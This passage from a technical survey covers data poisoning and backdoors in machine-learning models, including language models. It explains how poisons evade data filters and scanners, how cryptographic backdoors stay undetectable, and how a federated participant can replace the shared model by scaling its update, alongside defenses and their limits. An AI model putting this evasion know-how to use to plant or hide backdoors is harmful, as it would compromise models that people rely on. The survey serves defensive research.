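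With 3% poison and the filters in place, these attacks raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. Poisoners therefore have to plan for inspection, but those who do can still cause a lot of damage. The attacker in these experiments had major advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The filters were also fully automatic, and a person might have noticed some of the poison.

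### Filters that use learned features

Later filters compare the features a network has learned instead of the raw inputs. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoor poisons tend to leave a trace in these features. Because the network learns to rely on the shared trigger, the poisons' features shift in a common direction.

To find the trace, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features f(x_i) of all samples in one class. After subtracting their average μ, the defender finds the direction v in which the features vary most and gives each sample the score

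s_i = ((f(x_i) − μ) · v)²

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains. In Tran, Li and Madry's experiments, this brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

The filter depends on poisoned samples having different features from clean ones, and some attacks avoid this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the filter was given the class to search and flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images, and at best it caught about half of them. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

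Filters that use only the last layer's features also have trouble with gradient matching, because that attack doesn't directly force the poison's features toward the target's. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) instead summarize each image's features at many layers and compare the summary with the average for every class. They remove an image if it is closer to another class than to the one on its label. They reason that poison has to resemble the target's class at some level to change how the model classifies the target. Most of the poisons their filter missed had failed to affect the model anyway.

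Poison can also preserve the statistics that a data inspector checks. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) target image generators by changing how often two features occur together. Suppose one training image has only the first feature and another has only the second. If the attacker gives both features to one image and leaves the other with neither, each feature is as common as before. A defender who knows the correct rate of every feature would not notice the change, and would have to check every pair of features, which for 40 features means 780 pairs instead of 40 rates.

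Filters also do badly when only the poison's label is unusual. Many malware detectors learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to files that caused antivirus programs to mislabel them, while the files still looked much the same to the detectors. They trained eight types of detector on such files, aiming to get 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs misclassified. The detectors misclassified an average of 97.9% of the targets when the labels came from Microsoft Defender and 92.1% when they came from 13 antivirus engines combined.

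Six defenses, including spectral signatures, still left the attack with average success rates between 82.1% and 93.1%. Five were filters that discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison made up 3.7% of the training data, so a filter that ranked the samples correctly could have removed nearly all of it. In the experiments, however, the victim is assumed to collect the attacker's files. Checking where files came from, or checking for near-duplicates, might have kept many of them out.

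### Starting from a few known poisons

Human inspectors are an unreliable alternative. *SAGE* cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators examined poison from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the samples that had altered features but correct labels. *SAGE* therefore proposes a filter for defenders who have already confirmed a few samples as poison, for instance while investigating an incident.

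The standard setup on CIFAR-10 uses 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns each image into features z. The filter then estimates the probability that image i is poison:

p_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j))

The sums run over the verified images, sim is the cosine similarity, and g_j is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. The constant τ determines how much more weight the most similar images get. The defender removes an image if p_i is at least 0.5. With 20 clean and two poisoned verified images, p_i reaches 0.5 only if the poisoned images have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

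The table shows results with 1% of the training images poisoned. The first three attacks have no trigger and change pixels by at most 16 out of 255, and the other four are clean-label backdoors.

| Attack | Success without defense | Success after *SAGE* | Clean accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy after *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
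| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Against the three attacks without a trigger, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, at all three limits on pixel changes. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35–51% were clean. A rival filter, EPIC, also held gradient matching to 5% but discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images.

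The five-point loss of accuracy under gradient matching probably doesn't come from the discarded images. Another filter removed only 225 images on average in the same test, yet accuracy was almost as low, at 90.1%. Something else about the retraining may have differed.

The filter worked well in these experiments, but nearly half of triggered images still fooled the model in the worst backdoor case, and none of the attackers knew about the filter. An attacker who did could make the poisons less similar to one another, although this might weaken each of them. Clustering the poisons beats a nearest-neighbor filter, so a defender who used both filters might force the attacker to compromise. The defender also has to find the first two poisons, which the annotators' results suggest is difficult.

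### Poisoners and performance

A poisoner can usually rely on the victim's clean data to preserve the model's performance, and the poisoned language models described earlier scored about as well as clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of computer code could even lead developers to prefer the model trained on poisoned data.

Targeted poisoners still check performance, because a drop could alert the victim. Yang and colleagues tested all their poisoned malware detectors on clean files for this reason. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged files that are malicious with the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The clean detectors averaged 97.43%, and the poisoned ones averaged between 97.28% and 97.37%, depending on the labels and targets. These differences are too small for a developer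 to notice. Scores for one type of detector varied by more than a percentage point between settings and were sometimes higher than the clean score.

Mohus and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that preserves both the model's performance and the rates of the targeted features. A poisoner with a larger budget has more reason to worry about performance, because heavy poisoning lowered accuracy in some of the image experiments described earlier.

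Availability attackers want to lower a model's performance. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Zhe and Sakuma, 2025) studies data owners who make imperceptible changes to their images before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor model. Earlier methods needed to alter every image and became much less effective if even 20% of the data was clean. Zhe and Sakuma train a deliberately bad model on wrong labels, then choose image changes that should bring the victim's parameters close to that model's. The method reduced performance by more than 30% with only part of the data altered.

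Clean data keeps a model performing well, which helps a targeted poisoner but is the main obstacle for an availability attacker. Poor performance also reveals that something is wrong with the model, though people who only want to stop others from using their images may not mind this.

### The buyer's test set

Attackers who deliver a finished model have to make sure it performs well if the buyer tests it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model on data it has held back, so the firm would find it difficult to lie about the model's accuracy. However, the firm could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as to a few digits of the requested amount, and charge applicants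 to use it.

A buyer's accuracy test has limited precision. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The test could not reliably detect a loss of half a point, and many of the direct edits described earlier reduce accuracy by no more than that. The buyer also usually has no clean version of the model for comparison, so the attacker only has to deliver the accuracy the buyer expects.

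Ordinary tests are even less likely to find backdoors. If one in a million ordinary inputs activated the backdoor, a test with 10,000 ordinary inputs would have about a 1% chance of including one that activates it.

Keeping a backdoored model accurate helps hide the backdoor, because a buyer who tests accuracy could notice a bad model. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of undetectability includes this requirement, since if honest training gives an accurate model, an undetectable backdoored model must be accurate too. The attacker also needs the buyer to use the model, because a backdoor in a rejected model has no effect.

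Sabotage is the exception. An attacker who flips bits in a running model to ruin it doesn't have to pass an acceptance test, because the victim has already accepted the model. The loss of performance is the goal, though the attacker may still want to hide its cause.

### Scanning the finished model

Attackers who alter a model have to evade detection wherever someone scans models for tampering. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which an auditor has a model's weights but not its training data. Someone who downloads a public checkpoint is in this position.

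One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes as the first such method, is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's class. For each class k, the defender takes clean images x_i and searches for a small pattern v_k that moves all of them into that class, by minimizing

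Σ_i L(F_θ(x_i + v_k), k) + λ‖v_k‖₁

where ‖v_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is suspicious. The defender measures how far each pattern's size lies from the median, and divides by the median of these distances times a constant, usually 1.4826. Suppose that five classes need patterns of size 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median size is 95 and the median distance is 5, so the last class scores 75/7.4, or about 10, while none of the others scores more than 1.4.

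Neural Cleanse can flag a clean class as backdoored, and it can miss a real trigger if its search gets stuck. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), some clean classes have patterns that make a model assign almost any image to that class. In one CIFAR-10 test, the reconstructed "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane. Each class needs its own search, so the computation required grows with the number of classes.

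Trigger reconstruction cannot detect poison that has no trigger, and it is harder on language models because text can't be changed in small steps and the attacker's output could be almost anything. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that looks for the output instead of the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of clean prompts. If the token begins the attacker's fixed output, a backdoored model tends to complete that output whatever the prompt, whereas other tokens lead to varied text.

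In *ToxScreen*'s tests, ranking candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behavior recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three gradient-based search methods never found it. They found strings that made the model misbehave in other ways, so a scanner can prove that a model is vulnerable without showing that someone tampered with it.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, samples text from the model without a prompt and relies on the model reproducing poisoned training data it has memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner also does badly when the trigger is broad. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs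 via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

This scanner looks for poisoned text that the model has memorized, so it can also expose data poisoners whose poison passed every data filter. An attacker who edits weights without training on poisoned text should be harder to catch this way.

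Other scanners examine only the model's parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, reports that the program settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. It also reports that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, so a scanner that works on one developer's models may fail on another's.

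Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights of small fine-tuned language models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. When Khilar trained eight more models with a penalty meant to defeat the method, a trigger token no longer ranked first overall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, but the method could not reliably pick it out.

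False alarms are a serious problem when scanning a large collection of model checkpoints. If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints were tampered with, the weight-only detector that Zeng and colleagues tried would flag about 91 of them, along with about 9,700 clean ones.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there are some backdoors no practical scanner can detect. In their definition, the attacker produces a model and a secret key, and can use the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one produced by honest training. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

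Their first result covers black-box detectors, which can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's answer. This works for any model, and without the key nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also relies on this assumption.

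The construction doesn't hide the checker from someone who reads the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the construction to image classification and also found that it requires considerable extra computation.

The other main result covers white-box detectors, which have the full model and its training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, where the model is

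h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

Honest training draws the g_i and b_i at random and learns only the w_i. The attacker also learns the w_i from the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution related to a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input shifts each g_i · x by about a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. They give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

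These white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. Most networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive this. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the secret key by subtracting one from the other. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursue white-box undetectability in deeper networks, where an earlier approach relied on program obfuscation too slow for practical use.

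A victim may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. A client who supplies the random numbers and can verify the rest of the computation blocks the attack on random Fourier features. A client can also average the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which cancels small changes. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

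Fine-tuning might not help. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss is zero. Further training then changes nothing, which would at least give a client who tried to fine-tune the model reason to be suspicious.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoners cannot get this kind of protection just by choosing labels. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs activate the backdoor, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned samples. If training on m labeled samples produces a model that follows the rule, then that training is a way to learn the rule, and a defender with m labeled samples can run it too. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

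Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of samples reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorized most of the poisoned samples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

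Even with the proof, poisoning can still be hard to detect, because the defender needs labeled examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and an attacker can make these rare. Kaneko also used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to find such examples. It worked when the trigger required a few strings to be present together, but most attempts failed when it required ten. The proof also doesn't cover poisons whose inputs the attacker has optimized using the secret.

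Even so, the strongest known ways to hide a backdoor require control over the model or its training. Attackers who alter models need these methods when the victim has only the model to examine.

### What the victim inspects

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that defenders can inspect poisoned data only if they have it. The mislabeled stop signs in *BadNets* could therefore expose an attacker who slipped them into someone else's dataset, but not the malicious trainer, who hands over only the parameters.

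Victims who train their own models can inspect the data, test the model's accuracy and scan its weights. A targeted poisoner has to get past all of these checks, although the clean data usually keeps the model accurate. Victims who download a checkpoint can only test and scan the model, so an attacker has to preserve its accuracy and, if the victim scans it, hide the tampering. An attacker who flips bits in memory leaves the saved file unchanged, so a victim who checks only that file won't detect the attack.

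## Which models can be reached through data

An attacker with write access to a checkpoint can set its parameters to any values, while a data poisoner can only influence them through a training run that someone else controls. If poisoned data could produce every possible set of parameters, a poisoner could do anything a direct attacker can, and the two attacks would differ only in cost and in what the attacker has to hide. Researchers have proved that poisoned data can produce every set of parameters for some simple models but not for others. The answer for neural networks is less clear, partly because attackers seldom need one exact set of parameters.

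### When gradients cancel

Training stops changing the parameters when the average gradient over the training data is zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, base their definition of reachability on this. They fix the target parameters w that the attacker wants and ask whether any poison would make training stop at w. Let g(μ) be the average gradient at w over the clean data, and g(ν) the average over the poisoned samples. If poison makes up a share λ of the training set, w is reachable when the attacker can find poison such that

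(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) = 0

Training on the clean data moves the parameters away from the target w, so the gradient of the poisoned data at w, g(ν), must cancel the gradient of the clean data, g(μ). With r poisoned samples for each clean one, this requires g(μ) + r g(ν) = 0, so the smaller r is, the larger g(ν) must be.

In the one-parameter model from the first section, the clean example (x = 2, answer 6) has a slope of 4(2θ − 6), which is −8 at θ = 2. A poisoned example with the answer 2 has a slope of +8 there, so the two slopes cancel and training on one of each ends at θ = 2. If there are 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, the poisoned example needs a slope of 800, which the attacker can get by setting its answer to −196.

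This condition is easier to work with than the bilevel problem that poisoners usually face, because w is fixed and they don't have to predict the result of a training run. If the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, a zero gradient marks the lowest point and training should end there. But the loss of a neural network has many dips and flat places, so training may settle somewhere other than w even if the gradients at w cancel.

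### Why regression is easier to move than classification

Least-squares regression predicts w · x and minimizes the squared error. Apart from a constant factor, one sample with the answer y contributes the gradient (w · x − y)x. The attacker can point x in any direction and choose y to make the error as large as they like, so the poison can produce any gradient. Every w is therefore reachable with any amount of poison. Lu and colleagues reached the target w on a small synthetic dataset with every amount of poison they tested, but with less poison the samples had to lie further from the clean data.

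Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, is harder to move. With labels y of +1 and −1, let t = y(w · x). The model gets a sample right when t is positive, and a large t means it is confident. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and the inner product of w with one sample's gradient, which measures how far the gradient points along w, is

⟨w, g⟩ = −t / (1 + e^t)

For the gradients to cancel, these numbers must average zero over the clean and poisoned data. A harmful target misclassifies many clean samples, which have negative t, so the clean average ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is usually positive and the poison must contribute negative numbers. No sample can contribute less than about −0.278, the value at t ≈ 1.28. More extreme poison doesn't help, because at larger t the model is so confident that the loss is almost flat, and the gradient shrinks faster than t grows.

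The exact limit is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function: W(z) is the number u for which u·e^u = z. It gives a threshold for r,

τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0)

If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is 0.028, then τ is 0.028/0.278, or about 0.1, and the attacker needs about 10 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. With fewer, no set of poisoned samples can produce w. If the inputs can take any value, any ratio of poisoned to clean samples above τ is enough. Restrictions on the poison, such as a limit on pixel changes, can only make the task harder.

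Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on 200 points that logistic regression classifies perfectly when trained on clean data. They targeted parameters that misclassify every point. The attack reduced accuracy to zero only when the amount of poison reached the target's threshold.

For neural networks, and for models with more than two classes, the test can rule targets out but can't show that they are reachable. With c classes, W((c − 1)/e) replaces W(1/e) in the formula, which lowers the proven threshold to about a quarter of the two-class value when there are ten classes. Lu and colleagues still use the two-class formula for their ten-class experiments because it predicts the results better, so τ in those experiments is a rule of thumb, not a proven limit.

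### Direct changes as a yardstick

Lu and colleagues measured how far poisoning falls short of direct manipulation on a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.13% accuracy. The direct attack uses gradients to find a harmful change to the parameters, limited to a chosen size relative to the original parameters. Changes of relative size 0.5 and 1 lowered accuracy by 24.78 and 86.15 percentage points, respectively. TGDA, a poisoning attack from 2022, lowered it by 1.11 points with three poisoned samples per 100 clean ones.

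The poison changed the parameters by a relative size of 0.74, more than the direct change that caused a 24.78-point drop. Random changes of relative size 1 caused a 79.87-point drop in this network, so large changes often do serious damage. Training on mostly clean data can also change the parameters a lot, but it moves them to values where the network still works.

Lu and colleagues then tried to close the gap with an attack called Gradient Canceling, which refines one by Koh and colleagues. They took the directly altered parameters as the target w and a random sample of clean images as the starting poison. They kept the labels and repeatedly adjusted the images to reduce

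½ ‖g(μ) + r g(ν)‖²

which is zero when the gradients cancel. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The amounts of poison are relative to the clean data, so 100% means one poisoned sample for each clean one.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Direct change (the target) | TGDA, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% |
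|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 70.87 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04% | 20.03 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 24.78 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

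Much of the original gap was therefore due to weak attacks. But the comparison for the convolutional network uses only the milder target, and Lu and colleagues report no poison that matched the 86.15-point loss. When they used as much poison as clean data, the gradients did not cancel for targets whose threshold was above that amount.

The digit results also rely on poison that isn't made of valid images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of values in the clean data, 3% poison lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points instead of 9.55. When a filter also discarded samples with unusual gradients, the drop was 4.36 points, still about four times what TGDA achieved without a filter. Engstrom and colleagues used Gradient Canceling as a baseline on CIFAR-10, where no attack before theirs lowered accuracy by more than about one point. The table shows a drop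 of 13.73 points, so the results must depend heavily on the setup. Different limits on pixel values could be part of the reason.

### How many samples a target requires

A different argument, which compares losses instead of gradients, gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples. It comes from Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Suppose the attacker wants the parameters θ_p, but some rival θ fits the clean data better. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the poison has to make up the difference. If we ignore any penalty on large parameters, the number of poisoned samples must be at least

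[L(θ_p) − L(θ)] / max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)]

where L is the total loss on the clean data, ℓ is the loss on one sample, and the maximum is over all samples the attacker could add. If the rival's total loss is lower by 50, and no single sample can favor the target by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 25 samples. Every rival gives a valid bound, and the highest one is the most informative. In least-squares regression the maximum is infinite, so the bound falls to zero, which agrees with the result of Lu and colleagues.

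Suya and colleagues also describe an attack that adds one sample at a time. At each step it retrains the model and adds the sample whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target model. They prove that, for convex losses with a suitable penalty on large parameters, the retrained model gets as close as the attacker likes to any target that some dataset could produce.

In one test, researchers attacked an SVM trained on 15,682 census records to make it classify everyone in one low-income group as high-income. They used 1,866 poisoned samples, and the resulting model classified only 0.5% of the group correctly. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 1,667 samples. In a test on pictures of the digits 1 and 7, the attack used 1,737 samples, but the lower bound was only 874, so a more efficient attack may exist.

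Similar drops in accuracy required very different amounts of poison. On the digit pictures, 5,458 poisoned samples, equal to 42% of the clean dataset, lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 90.2%. On pictures of dogs and fish, 32 samples, equal to less than 2%, lowered it from 98.5% to 89.8%. As in the feature collision test on dogs and fish, this classifier had more features than training images, which may have made it easier to alter.

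### Copying a gradient attack with data

Some attackers can send gradients as well as data. A malicious participant in federated learning, for example, can report any vector the server will accept. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that, in one convex setting, such attacks are not much more powerful than data poisoning.

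In one collaborative learning setting, each participant has a personal model, and a penalty ties the personal models to a shared one. If every participant's loss is convex, a malicious participant who manipulates gradients can bring the shared model to a given target if and only if one who falsifies only data can bring it as close to that target as they like. The theorem assumes that the learning rate is constant, that the malicious gradients converge to a fixed value, and that participants who supply enough honest data end up with the personal model they want.

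The proof turns the gradient attack into a poisoning attack. Once the malicious gradients have converged, the attacker could get the same effect by reporting a fixed personal model that produces the same gradient. The attacker can then use this model to label many inputs and submit them as ordinary data, and training will reproduce the model.

The theorem puts no limit on how much data this takes. In linear regression a single sample is enough, but that sample gets more extreme as the number of participants grows, and a simple outlier filter could catch it. In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the shared model to classify each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. This took 2,000 poisoned samples against 60,000 honest ones from ten other participants. Some of the poisoned samples weren't valid images, and a version of the attack that used only valid images needed significantly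 more.

These small numbers depend on the penalty, which was the squared distance between the personal and shared models. As in least-squares regression, the pull of a squared distance grows without limit, so one participant with an extreme model can outweigh everyone else. When Farhadkhani and colleagues penalized the unsquared distance, which limits each participant's pull, even the gradient attack failed. Their theory doesn't cover deep networks in general, though it essentially applies to an attacker who targets only the last layer.

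In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested the same idea on neural networks. At every training step, their attacker computes a malicious gradient and then searches for images and labels whose real gradient resembles it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in most networks.

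In one setting, with plain stochastic gradient descent and 1% poison, the attack still made training collapse in three of four runs. The poison consisted entirely of valid images. The malicious gradient that worked best stays fairly close to honest ones. It starts from the average honest gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's usual spread.

With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, the poison slowed training but didn't ruin the model. At 20% poison, the network reached its best accuracy of 61–63% after 17 to 34 epochs, instead of 67% after 4. When the attacker could send gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce accuracy to chance with either optimizer. The poison also did less damage when it had to look like real images.

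This attack is data poisoning because the attacker supplies only samples, but the attacker also sees the model's current weights and makes new poisoned samples at every training step. Someone who posts images on the web and waits for a developer to collect them can do neither. The result shows that a small share of the data can produce a very harmful sequence of gradients, but not that a fixed set of poisoned images could do the same.

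It also doesn't contradict the thresholds of Lu and colleagues, which concern the parameters where training converges. A poisoner who only wants to ruin a model can instead prevent training from converging. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) found a mild case of this in linear regression in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They calculated the most disruptive way to alter 50 of 320 training labels within a set limit, and the altered labels made the training loss swing up and down.

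### Unreachable parameters, reachable behavior

The main objection to this line of research is that attackers usually want a behavior and don't care which parameters produce it. Many sets of parameters can produce the same behavior. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such arrangements.

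Scaling a model's weights can make poisoning easier, but swapping neurons doesn't, because the gradients swap places too. If an attacker halves all the weights of a logistic regression model, every score is halved and the model becomes less confident, but no prediction changes. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of the target for the digit classifier, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

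In one example with three training points, the target model's parameters are twice those that clean training produces. An attacker would need about two-thirds as many poisoned samples as clean ones to reach that target. But the target model makes exactly the same predictions as the clean model, so an attacker who wanted only those predictions would need no poison.

The results for the convolutional network support the same objection. The two-class formula gives a threshold of 0.98 for its target, and so a proven limit of about 0.25. The attack therefore could not reach the exact target with 10% poison, but it still caused about four-fifths of the target's loss of accuracy.

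To show that a behavior is unreachable, a defender would have to rule out every choice of parameters that produces it. Lu and colleagues' definition allows for this by letting the attacker name a set of acceptable targets and succeed by reaching any of them. The relevant threshold is then the lowest in the set, and nobody knows how to search all the possible parameters of a large network for it. The threshold for one target is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could produce a behavior such as a backdoor.

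Poison can also control a model's parameters in fine detail when no clean data competes with it. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) embedded a QR code in the weights of a language model's output layer by fine-tuning the model on text optimized for that purpose. This text was the entire fine-tuning set, so there were no gradients from clean data to cancel.

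Some defenders try to bound all the models that poisoning could produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate bounds on the parameters at each training step that hold for every poisoned dataset within a given limit on what the attacker can change. If no parameters inside the final bounds show the unwanted behavior, no poisoning within that limit can cause it, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's target. But the bounds also include parameters that no poison could produce, and they can become too loose to prove anything.

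In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues avoided this looseness by writing the poison, the whole training run and the final test as one optimization problem and solving it exactly. The solution is provably the worst possible attack, but only for one choice of starting parameters and one order of the data. So far the method works only on small linear models. With 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels.

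## Attacks that fall between data and parameters

Some training setups don't cleanly separate data from parameters. Participants may exchange model updates, outside code may decide how each example is used, or one model may write the training data for another. In these cases, what an attacker supplies doesn't always indicate what the attacker has to hide or preserve.

### One participant among many

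In federated learning, a server trains a shared model without access to the training data. In a typical round, the server sends the current model to a small share of the participants, each of them trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into the next shared model (Wei and Liu, 2024, *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*).

If G is the shared model's parameters and θ_i is what participant i has after local training, the new shared model is

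G′ = G + (η/n) Σ_i (θ_i − G)

where the sum runs over the participants chosen for that round, n is the total number of participants, and η is the server's own learning rate. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) noticed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* that a participant can solve this equation backward. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X should submit

θ_a = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ_{i≠a} (θ_i − G)

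The attacker can't see the last sum, which contains the other participants' changes. But late in training those changes are small and mostly cancel out, which leaves

θ_a ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G)

Suppose ten participants share the one-parameter model from the first section, all of them take part in each round, and η = 1. The shared parameter is 3 and the attacker wants 2. The attacker submits 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7. If the other nine submit 3, the average is 2, so the attacker has replaced the model with a single update.

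Scaling model updates is a much more powerful attack than falsifying local data. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word a user would type. Eight attackers who scaled their updates made the backdoor work half the time, while attackers who only poisoned their own data needed 400 participants to do the same.

In a backdoor attack on federated learning, the attacker supplies parameters, so this is model-level manipulation, but other participants continue the training. Everyone uses the shared model and would notice a drop in accuracy on its main task, so the backdoored model still has to perform well on that task. Later rounds of honest training also tend to gradually remove the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last about twice as long by confining them to parameters that honest updates hardly change.

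The attacker may also have to get past a filter. An update of −7 among nine updates of 3 is easy to spot. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, describe attackers who add a term to their training loss that penalizes differences between the malicious update and honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did much the same, minimizing

α L_model + (1 − α) L_anomaly

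where L_model covers both the main task and the backdoor, and L_anomaly measures whatever the server's filter is expected to check. A smaller α makes the update look more ordinary but leaves less room for the backdoor. Some servers can't run such a filter at all, because they use encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates, to protect participants' privacy.

Capping the size of each update is a simpler defense. If the server in the example limits every change to at most 1, the lowest value the attacker can submit is 2, and the average moves only to 2.9. To move it further, the attacker has to take part in many rounds or control many participants, and honest updates move the model back between the attacker's rounds.

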